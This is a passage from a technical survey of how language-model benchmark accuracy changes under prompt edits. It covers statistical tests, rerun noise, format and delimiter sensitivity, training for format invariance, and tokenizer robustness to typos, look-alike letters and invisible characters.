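For a fall from 0.80 to 0.75, h is about −0.12. By the usual rules of thumb, a size from 0.01 to 0.2 is "very small" and one from 0.2 to 0.5 is "small". The formula gives more weight to differences near 0 or 1, where they are easier to detect, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 counts for about twice as much as one from 0.8 to 0.6. This weighting is a statistical convention, and the two falls may matter equally to a user, who loses 20 correct answers in every 100 either way.

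Cohen's h solves the problems of asymmetry and zero scores, but when computed from overall accuracy it is −0.12 in both case A and case B. Ackerman and colleagues instead compute it for each item, divide by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, and average both the signed and the absolute values. For Llama 3 70B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the signed average was −0.04 and the absolute average was 0.15, so many answers had improved while others got worse. With only one transformation and right-or-wrong marks, a broken item scores −1 and a repaired item +1. The signed average is then the delta, and the absolute average is the share of items that changed, which is 20% in case A and 7% in case B. The delta and the share of changed items are enough for most reports.

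### When broken and repaired items cancel out

One of the edits in the perturber library swaps words that people often confuse, such as "their" and "there". On ARC-Challenge, Tran found that this edit left every model's accuracy almost unchanged, although about 50 of each model's answers changed. If 50 items change with no net effect, about 25 have gone from right to wrong and about 25 from wrong to right. McNemar's test would correctly show no significant difference, because average accuracy hasn't changed. But a user who asks the edited version of one of the first 25 questions gets a wrong answer, when the original wording would have produced a right one.

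Tran's scoring method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and takes the highest. The model doesn't write any text, so the changes don't come from random word choice or from errors in extracting an answer. Some of them probably affect questions on which two options were nearly tied, where almost any disturbance could reverse their order.

The examples also suggest that an edit can do harm without adding tokens. Doubling a space added tokens, but swapping a confusable word changed an answer with the token count unchanged. Twelve selected examples can't establish what caused the changes.

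### Rerunning the original prompt

If a model gets a question right with probability p on each run, two runs of the same prompt will get different marks with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is zero for a question the model always gets right and 50% for one it gets right half the time. Eighty questions of the second kind would produce about 40 changed items, as many as in case A, without any edit to the prompts.

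The obvious control is to run the original prompt again and add the results to the matrix as another column. If 38 items change on the rerun and 40 change after the edit, the edit probably had very little effect. If only three change on the rerun, the edit caused most of the 40 changes.

Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice with Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. The mark changed on 1.3% of them, while overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Changing the hardware or the software that serves the model changed the mark on 2.4% to 2.8% of questions. A tester who runs the original prompts on one system and the transformed ones on another will count some of these changes as effects of the edit.

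Kübler and colleagues then tested compressed versions of the model, and two of them show why the share of changed marks is hard to interpret alone. One version changed the marks on 8.7% of questions and left accuracy practically the same. Another changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. The team concludes that researchers should test the direction of the changes, because there is no principled value to expect for their number. Testing the direction is right for deciding whether a model got worse on average. But a tester interested in stability needs a value to compare the number with, and a rerun on the same system provides one.

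Edits can cause far more variation than reruns. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether models made the right calls to software tools. Reruns changed the result on 0.7% to 2.7% of items, depending on the model. For a small Llama model, rewording the prompts without changing the requested call produced a typical spread in paired scores about 58 times the spread from reruns. The ratio was this large partly because reruns in that set-up varied so little. Reruns can vary much more when a model chooses its words with more randomness. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

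Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. Wang's formula compares two models, but it works equally well if A is the mark on the original prompt and B the mark on its transformed copy:

Var(A − B) = Varₓ(E[A − B]) + Eₓ(Var[A − B]).

Varₓ(E[A − B]) measures how much the average effect of the edit differs from one question x to another. Eₓ(Var[A − B]) is the noise from rerunning the model on the same text. Running each version K times and averaging divides this noise by K but does not change the variation between questions. Testing more questions reduces the uncertainty from both.

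Pairing results by problem and averaging over many runs can make much smaller differences detectable. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, and Wang estimates that two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are only a guide for comparing two versions of a prompt on one model, where the noise could well be different.

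Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, unless the tester wants to study the low temperature itself. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above a half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure. This removes the noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. An edit that lowers a chance from 51% to 49% would then turn a reliable success into a reliable failure, though its effect would be barely noticeable at the normal temperature.

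### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues filled outcome matrices for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, using more than 1,800 runs. Newer models have since replaced all those in the main tests. Of the eight benchmarks, MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA are multiple-choice, and the models had to give the letter of the answer. The other two are HumanEval, which requires code, and GSM8K, which requires worked solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores probably understate its ability.

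The table gives the drop, in percentage points, on the multiple-choice benchmarks when the prompt contains no worked examples. Each figure is for the most harmful edit in its family.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added persona or emotion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
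| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits, such as typos and extra spaces, hurt every model by a similar amount. Padding hurt mainly the open models. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

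These figures overstate the effect of a typical edit, because each comes from the worst of several edits. Inserting runs of spaces between words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points, while putting spaces around punctuation lowered it by 0.2. Padding a prompt with quotation marks lowered the same model's score by 1.9 points, but padding with spaces raised it by 1.5. Choosing the worst result also exaggerates the drop through chance, more so in a family with six edits than in one with two. The largest figure in the table, 21.6 points, matches the paper's headline drop of about 21%. The version that Tran cites gave 12%, so a figure quoted from Brittlebench is ambiguous without the version.

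Romanou and colleagues also found that a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A swap in any of the 15 pairs of models counts as a change, so this is a weaker result than a reversal between two given models, which is how Tran describes it. Correlations between the old and new rankings ranged from about 0.63 for padding with line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings were generally steadier when the prompt included worked examples. Models with nearly equal scores may also swap places when rerun without any edit, and without a column of reruns there is no way to tell how much of the 63% comes from that.

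**Splitting the variance.** The central idea of Brittlebench is to divide the variation in an outcome matrix into item difficulty and brittleness:

Var(Y) = Var(item means) + mean of the variances within items.

Y is the 0 or 1 in each cell. In the four-item matrix at the start of this section, the item means are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and the overall mean is 0.5625. Because Y is always 0 or 1, its variance is the mean times one minus the mean, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. The variances within the four items are 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.109. The variance of the item means makes up the other 0.137. Brittleness is therefore 0.109/0.246, or 44% of the total variance.

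By this measure, brittleness accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each condition was run only once, so a mark that would have changed on a rerun of the same text also counts as brittleness.

When brittleness is measured as a share of variance, a model can also look more brittle because it has become better at the hard questions. If the model had answered item 4 in the small matrix correctly in every version instead of incorrectly, the same number of answers would depend on the wording, but the item means would be closer together, so the total variance would fall to 0.152 and brittleness would rise from 44% to 72%.

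Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for why brittleness accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They say models have reached similar levels on the content, so the form of the question makes more of the difference. Guessing could have the same effect, especially on GPQA's very hard science questions, since a model that doesn't know the answer may choose a different letter after any small change. A rerun column would help here too, at least for models that answer with some randomness.

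Romanou and colleagues also tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 would be more robust if it reasoned step by step before answering. They edited the six multiple-choice benchmarks by adding typos, deleting function words and inserting extra spaces. Across 83,870 questions, the model was right only with reasoning on 3,413 and right only without it on 1,454, a highly significant gain in accuracy by McNemar's test. But the average drop caused by the edits shrank by only about a seventh, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. With so many questions, even that small improvement in robustness was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

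The edits may have damaged the reasoning itself. GPT-5 rated the quality of the written reasoning about 2.6 points lower out of 100 when the prompt contained an edit. It also gave higher ratings to reasoning that led to right answers, but this is weak evidence that better reasoning caused the right answers. The grading prompt included the correct answer, so GPT-5 may have given lower ratings to reasoning that pointed to the wrong option, even though it was instructed to ignore whether the model had got the question right.

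### Testing many transformations

If none of perturber's 68 transformations affects a model, a tester who tries them all should still expect three or four to look significant at the 5% level by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 68 transformations, the threshold becomes 0.05/68, or about 0.0007. Even for four, it is 0.0125, which case B narrowly misses with a p-value of 0.0129. *Compared to What?* (2026), a study of edits to medical prompts, applies this correction for 12 tests.

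The correction has to cover every transformation the tester tried, including those left out of the report. It also makes real effects harder to detect, so testing many transformations requires more items or more runs. A tester who decides beforehand to test only one transformation doesn't need the correction.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results across benchmarks, and the best choice depends on the kind of damage expected. Pooling adds up the broken and repaired items from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once, which works well when a small loss affects all of them. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and is a compromise. The "max drop" test is meant to detect a loss on a single benchmark. It compares the most significant drop with the most significant drops in simulations where a coin toss decides whether each changed item was broken or repaired.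 Because each simulation also picks the worst benchmark, the test accounts for how much chance exaggerates the worst result. Applying the same idea to the worst of several edits takes more care, because the edits share the same questions and so their results aren't independent.

The same dependence affects any average over many variants. Ten paraphrases each of 200 questions make 2,000 rows, but if a model doesn't know an answer, it will probably fail on all ten paraphrases. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for this kind of grouping made the standard error three times as large. A common solution is the bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result, and does this many times to measure how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in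 Language Models* draws whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, so that related answers stay together. It also includes a test on two samples from the same model, where finding a difference would indicate a fault in the method.

### Comparing answers without a key

All of these calculations need a mark for each answer. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether an edit has changed a model's free-text replies when nobody has marked them. Because replies vary from run to run, they compare many replies to each version:

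1. Collect k replies to the original prompt and k to the transformed copy.
2. Convert each reply to an embedding and measure how similar the replies are, both among the originals and between the originals and the transformed set.
3. Calculate the distance between these two collections of similarity scores. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
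4. Shuffle all 2k replies into two random groups, calculate the distance again, and repeat this B times.

The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one)/(1 + B), where B is the total number of shuffles. If the edit had no effect, the labels "original" and "transformed" would be arbitrary, and the real distance should be typical of the shuffled distances. Shuffling reuses the existing replies, so it needs no more model runs.

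In one experiment, the researchers added an instruction to act in a certain role before a healthcare question. They expected medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, to make no difference, and roles such as comedian or child to change the replies. On GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a referee for a machine-learning conference) did. On Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, three of the medical roles had a significant effect and none of the other roles did.

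A measured distance well above zero can be ordinary variation between samples. For GPT-4, the role of doctor gave a distance of 0.22, which was not significant. The experiment included 72 comparisons, eight roles on each of nine models, and used the usual significance thresholds. Eighteen comparisons passed the 5% level, where chance alone would produce three or four. Some of the effects are therefore almost certainly real, but any one that barely passes could easily be a false positive.

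The test detects only differences that the embedding captures. A significant result means that the replies have shifted, not that they have become worse. If the result isn't significant, there may have been too few replies to detect a shift. Rauba and colleagues found that changes were harder to detect in longer prompts.

In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked language models for advice on a patient's cardiovascular risk. They changed some details that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name, and others that should, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group. Which model did best depended on how often the tester would tolerate a response to an irrelevant change. Phi-3 did best when the limit was 1%, and Mistral 7B did best when it was 5%.

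Even a shift that clearly exceeds the noise may have little to do with the detail the tester changed. *Compared to What?* measures each edit to a medical prompt against both repeated runs of the unchanged prompt and ordinary paraphrases. Some edits changed the model's answers more than reruns did, but no more than paraphrases did.

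## Changing the format around a prompt

Researchers use "prompt format" to refer to at least four kinds of edit. They may change the labels and punctuation inside a prompt, wrap it in markup such as Markdown, JSON or XML, pad its ends with spaces or quotation marks, or ask for the answer in a particular format. The examples below apply each edit to the same short question.

| Edit | Text sent to the model |
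|---|---|
| None | Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
| Labels and delimiters | QUESTION - Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
| XML wrapper | `<input>Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?</input>` |
| Padding | `""" Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? """` |
| Requested answer format | Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? Reply with JSON only, in the form `{"answer": "..."}` |

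The correct reply to the first four prompts is "Mercury". The last one requires `{"answer": "Mercury"}`, so the model must also follow a formatting rule. Its delta doesn't belong in the same average as the others because the task is different.

### How a format edit can affect the answer

Tran attributes the effect of padding to position, since text added before the question moves every later token. Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, padding with quotation marks lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score and padding with spaces raised it, although both move the question. Padding at the end doesn't move the question, but it changes the text just before the reply.

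Prompt length also seems to matter little. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested five templates, most of which also requested an answer format, and added spaces so that all versions of a prompt had the same number of characters. The accuracy gap between the best and worst templates averaged 0.391, and it was 0.394 among prompts whose token counts differed by no more than 5%.

Markup can also affect how a model interprets a question. Backticks, tags and triple quotation marks often enclose code or quoted text, so a model may describe or continue a question placed inside them instead of answering it.

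A third possibility is that some formats look more like the text a model learned from. Base models are the best place to look for this, since they have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) covers two base models working as agents, which choose actions and read the results. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 14.7% of tasks on its first attempt when everything was in JSON, 30.7% in Markdown and 38% in XML. It reached 42% with Markdown for the reasoning and XML for the actions. Ordinary documents contain a lot of reasoning in Markdown and very little inside JSON strings, so the result fits the explanation. But the model also had to write its actions in each format, and JSON may be harder to write.

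### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, an algorithm that estimates how far accuracy can move when only labels and delimiters change. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats. Its basic unit is a field:

field = casing(descriptor) + separator + text.

In "Passage: ", followed by the passage, the descriptor is "Passage", the separator is a colon and a space, and the casing rule leaves the word unchanged. Other rules join fields and number the options in a list, for example as (A), [A] or I. Two formats are equivalent if their structure and descriptors are the same, so "PASSAGE - " is equivalent to "Passage: ", but "Text: " is not. When the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match, so the prompt never refers to options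 that aren't there.

The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. Testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions would take 800,000 runs, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy. (It is a Beta distribution, which narrows as results come in.)
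2. Draw a random value from each distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
3. Run that format on a small batch of new questions and update its distribution with the results.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then spend the other half looking for the lowest accuracy in the same way.

A format that got 18 of its first 20 questions right will usually produce a higher draw than one that got 9 right, so most of the first half of the budget goes to strong candidates. The weaker format still gets tested occasionally, in case it scored low by chance. With 40,000 runs, 5% of the full number, the estimate came within 2 percentage points of the true spread.

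Sclar and colleagues used this budget and 320 formats to test two large models on 53 classification tasks.

| | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median spread | 0.171 | 0.064 |
| Spread exceeded by about a quarter of tasks | 0.292 | 0.148 |
| Largest spread | 0.876 | 0.562 |
| What the scorer checked | Which option had the highest probability | How the written answer began |

The two columns use different scorers because GPT-3.5 did not provide the probabilities of all its options. On other models, checking the written answer produced larger spreads, so the scorer probably isn't why GPT-3.5 looks steadier.

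In the most extreme single change, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the task's four labels would score 25%, so with the colons the model must have strongly favored wrong labels. Changes this large were rare. A single edit moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when the scorer compared probabilities, and in 24% when it checked the written answer.

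The effect of a format also differed between models, so a comparison made in one format may not hold in another. When either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA-2 led by at least 2 points in one format, the other version led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

### Why a range is not an average delta

The gap between the best and worst accuracy never shrinks as testers add formats, because each new result either falls inside the existing range or extends it. If the accuracies of all possible formats follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected gap depends heavily on how many formats the tester tries.

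| Formats tried | Expected range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points |
| 320 | about 17 points |

The model is equally sensitive in every row. If the original format is typical, the average delta is also zero in every row.

Sclar and colleagues also found that the spread grows as more formats are sampled. Going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. When they sampled only ten formats per task, the median spread across models was 7.5 points, which isn't comparable to the 17.1 points from 320 formats.

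One bad format can also produce most of the range in a model's scores. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, testing 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU was 33.0% with a question mark and 78.6% with "@", a range of almost 46 points, but its average across the 30 was 69.3%, about 9 points below the best. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance among the delimiters, and few people would choose it to separate examples.

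### Delimiters and wording in 2025

Even so, Su and colleagues' other results are hard to dismiss. MMLU scores varied by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B depending on the separator, and ordinary separators such as "&" and "#" were among those that did badly. On a test of common sense, scores varied more for Llama 3.1 70B (40 points) than for the 8B version (29 points).

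Telling Qwen2.5 7B which delimiter the prompt used raised its accuracy on MMLU by 14 points, which suggests that it had trouble separating one example from the next. Su and colleagues also found that, on a dictionary-lookup task, the models' attention to the words that mattered for the answer was higher when the delimiter was good.

*PromptPrism* (2025) reports a smaller effect with a milder set of delimiters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 51.3 and 57.1 with line breaks, tabs, spaces and number signs, and the differences were not statistically significant. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed as well as the delimiters.

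*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models with ten prompts that someone might plausibly write. The prompts vary the wording, the position of the question and whether the model should reason step by step, so the results reflect more than format. Depending on the model, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.5 to 10.6 on AGIEval (another multiple-choice benchmark) and 2 to 7.9 on MATH.

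The multiple-choice figures exclude one prompt that sharply lowered every model's score. It told the model to reply with only a single letter and then to conclude with "The best answer is" and the letter. These instructions conflict, and the first leaves no room for reasoning, so the drop, which Nalbandyan and colleagues call "a curious phenomenon", looks more like the result of a flawed format request than a sign of general fragility.

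SCORE also reports a consistency rate, the share of all pairs of answers to a question that agree. If a model answers B to eight of ten prompts and C to the other two, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64%. Llama 3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 70B on MMLU-Pro, but their consistency was nearly the same, at 70.8% and 72%. Answers can also disagree without any rewording. When Llama 3.1 8B was given one fixed prompt and chose its words with some randomness, its consistency on the same benchmark was only 54.4%.

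*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is a published collection of more than 250 million model answers for studying how such choices combine. It varies the prompts for 7,800 multiple-choice questions in five ways: the numbering of the options (6 variants), the separator between them (7), their order (6), the wording of the instruction (13), and whether the prompt includes worked examples (2). Together these give 6,552 versions of each question. The main models were small open ones with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

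An OLMo model scored from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, depending on the version of the prompt. The range is so wide partly because it compares the two most extreme of thousands of combinations, each tested on 100 questions. Some orders of the answer options also always put the correct one in the same place, such as first, where a model that favors the first option would score close to 100%. Averaging over all the other choices better shows the effect of a single choice. For Mistral 7B, this average differed by 8 points between the best and worst wordings of the instruction.

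The same averaging helps with choosing a prompt. For prompts without worked examples, Habba and colleagues found that choosing the best value for each of the other four choices separately worked better than reusing the best complete prompt seen so far, unless tens of millions of results were available. A complete prompt can score highest by luck on a few questions, but the average for one separator is less affected by luck because it draws on many prompts. Accuracy varied less when prompts included worked examples, though some ranges still exceeded 20 points.

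### Markup and answer formats in 2026

Markup around the input seems to make little difference to recent instruction-tuned models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compares Markdown with plain text in prompts containing 10 to 160 instructions, and measures how many the model followed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference never exceeded 1.2 points. Gemini Flash scored 5.1 points higher with Markdown at 80 instructions, but at every other length the difference was under 2 points, and neither format was consistently better. Only Qwen 35B scored fairly consistently higher with one format, plain text, which led by 4.8 points at 160 instructions. Formatting edits also had little effect on the two strongest models in Golsefid's test.

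Markup can still matter if it reorganizes the content. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026), a system drafted contract bids from notes written either as prose or as nested XML. Its drafts were judged to answer the request in 23 of 31 runs with prose and 15 of 31 with XML. The XML version put the requester in a tag at the top of the notes, which may have led the system to restate who was asking. With so few runs, the difference could also be chance (p ≈ 0.07, Fisher's exact test).

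Requesting a particular answer format has larger effects, at least on open models. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared ten models' free-form answers with their answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. In some runs they only requested the format, and in others they also enforced it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format's rules.

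| Model | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The figures are average changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The first six models, which have public weights, all lost accuracy from the request alone. The three newer closed models gained slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that the request causes most of the loss on open models and enforcement adds less. GPT-5.4 nano is an exception. On mathematics, asking for XML lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points and enforcing XML lowered it by 59.4.

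Formatting mistakes alone are unlikely to explain these losses. When the program couldn't read an answer in the requested format, it searched the whole response, and for mathematics another model judged whether the answer was equivalent to the correct one. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. This fits the idea that reasoning and formatting interfere with each other when the model has to do both at once.

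Mehta found much larger gaps, up to 76 points for Phi-4, but these arose mostly because the program could not parse the answers. The 24-token response limit also left almost no room for reasoning in the template that required it before the answer.

A format request may influence the content of an answer when several answers are acceptable. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tests this by adding one exact sentence, such as a request to reply in JSON or XML, to a prompt that asks for a word. One version asks only for square brackets around the word, which is a useful control because it imposes a format without using a data language. If brackets changed the answers as much as JSON did, the cause would be the request for any format at all.

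The closed models in these tests are mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their families, so the results are limited evidence about the largest current models. The results still suggest that testers should measure format sensitivity separately for each model, since an open model and a closed one of similar age can respond quite differently to the same request.

### Training a model to ignore the format

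Some researchers try to remove the sensitivity during training by showing a model the same example in many forms. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), found that these forms can conflict. Each form produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change training would make to every parameter. In a small Llama model, the gradients from at least two forms had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, reduced their size by about a fifth.

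Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, adapts a method for merging separately trained models. It sets the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero. For each parameter, it then checks whether the positive or negative values have the larger total and averages only those. If three forms give +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5, the ordinary average is about +0.13, but Prompt-TIES ignores the −0.5 and uses +0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes random values instead of the smallest ones.

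Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with human-written templates. These templates vary both wording and structure, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles changes to delimiters or padding alone. The main measure was how much the score on a single question varied across templates, counting only questions that the model got right with at least one template. On the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, both methods roughly halved this variance compared with the other training methods. The smaller model also became more accurate, while the other lost some accuracy.

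This measure can improve when a model becomes consistently wrong. If the model sometimes answered a question correctly before training but always gets it wrong afterward, the question drops out of the calculation and the variance falls. Sadrieh's examples include a question that the trained model answered wrongly with every template.

The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and suggests that the added parameters don't combine well in this way. But only the large models used LoRA, so their size could also be the cause. Mixing all the templates at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. Whatever the training method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained large, at 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model.

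## Typos, character substitution and reversible encodings

Character edits change the words of a question, which format edits mostly leave alone. Some of these changes are invisible on a screen. A person may read the same word as before while the model receives different tokens.

### One word in four versions

Most tokenizers store a fixed list of character sequences that were common in the text used to build them. ByT5's tokenizer instead splits text into bytes, the units in which computers store it. An English letter takes one byte, and letters from other alphabets usually take two or more.

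*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of how several tokenizers split "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro". The table also shows two edits that leave the word looking the same. One replaces the first "o" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter, and the other inserts a zero-width space, an invisible character, in the middle of the word.

| Version | On the screen | GPT-4o's tokenizer | ByT5's tokenizer |
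|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | doctor | doctor | 6 bytes |
| Typo | doctro | doct + ro | The same 6 bytes in another order |
| Look-alike letter | doctor | Other pieces, because the stored word no longer matches | 7 bytes |
| Invisible character | doctor | At least two pieces, with a cut at the hidden character | 9 bytes |

The model uses each token's number to look up its embedding. The numbers for "doct" and "doctor" are unrelated, so the model has to learn the connection from text that contains such misspellings. Tokenizers also split the same typo differently. Llama 3.2's, for example, produces "do", "ct" and "ro". Two of the 14 tokenizers in the study, those of mBERT and XGLM, remove or replace invisible characters before splitting the text, so the model never receives them.

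The number of tokens an edit splits a word into poorly predicts how much harm the edit does. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" replaces one common token with another, but 6 of the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested then answered incorrectly.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Existing models differ in size, training text and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models, each with about a billion parameters, using the same architecture, mixture of training text and starting values. Any token shared by two tokenizers also started with the same embedding in both models.

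The researchers trained each model on about 100 billion tokens. Some tokenizers fit more text into a token than others, so the ByT5 model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the XGLM model on 477. To check whether this difference affected robustness, the researchers trained four models again on identical text and found that robustness hardly changed.

The test has 4,941 multiple-choice items in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Most are versions of 40 very easy questions, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers edited these questions by hand to imitate real variations in writing. The rest cover basic arithmetic and science. The score is the performance drop rate, so 0.11 means accuracy fell by 11% of its original value.

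| Edit | Language | Average drop | Range across the 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | English | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| Invisible characters | Farsi | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Invisible characters | Chinese | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Typos | English | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Styled letters, such as circled or script ones | English | 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

Invisible characters probably do more harm in Farsi because ordinary Farsi spelling uses some of them to control how letters join. A misplaced one can disturb both the spacing and the shape of a word. Removing them doesn't fully solve the problem, since the XGLM model still had a drop of 0.19.

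The ranges in the table are less informative than they look. The English set has 1,180 items across 42 types of edit, or about 28 per type, so a drop of 0.11 is roughly three questions. Averaging over 14 models doesn't help much, because they all answer the same few questions.

Styled letters caused a drop above 0.5 in every model except XGLM, which had a drop of 0.11. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that turns circled, script and similar letters into plain ones, before splitting the text into tokens. NFKC loses some information, since it also turns "m²" into "m2". It doesn't convert the Cyrillic "o" to the Latin "o", because Unicode treats them as separate letters.

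The model with the smallest average drop, 0.17, used TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that the model does well because its tokenizer tends to split a word the same way whether or not the word is capitalized or follows a space. But this model also got the fewest unedited questions right, 76% compared with 87% for the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, whose average drop was 0.26. Multiplying each model's accuracy on unedited questions by one minus its average drop gives about 63% of edited questions right for TokenMonster and 64% for Llama 3.2. These are rough estimates, since the averages cover different mixes of questions, but they suggest that a user with messy text would gain nothing by choosing the model with the smaller drop.

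The same problem affects a proposed remedy, which converts a finished model's predictions from tokens to bytes. The conversion reduced the average drop of the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer from 0.26 to 0.17, but accuracy on the unedited questions fell from 86% to 65%. Accuracy on the edited questions therefore probably fell too, from about 64% to 54%.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or training length. Their results support this for styled letters but not for typos and similar noise in English. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the drop from English noise shrank from 0.20 at 300 million parameters to 0.15 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 7 billion, while the drop from styled letters stayed between 0.57 and 0.60.

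Models that companies trained on far more text, with the same tokenizers, show a similar pattern.

| Tokenizer | English noise, test model | English noise, released model | Styled letters, test model | Styled letters, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.16 | −0.03 (Qwen3 8B) | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.16 | 0.01 (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.59 | 0.47 |

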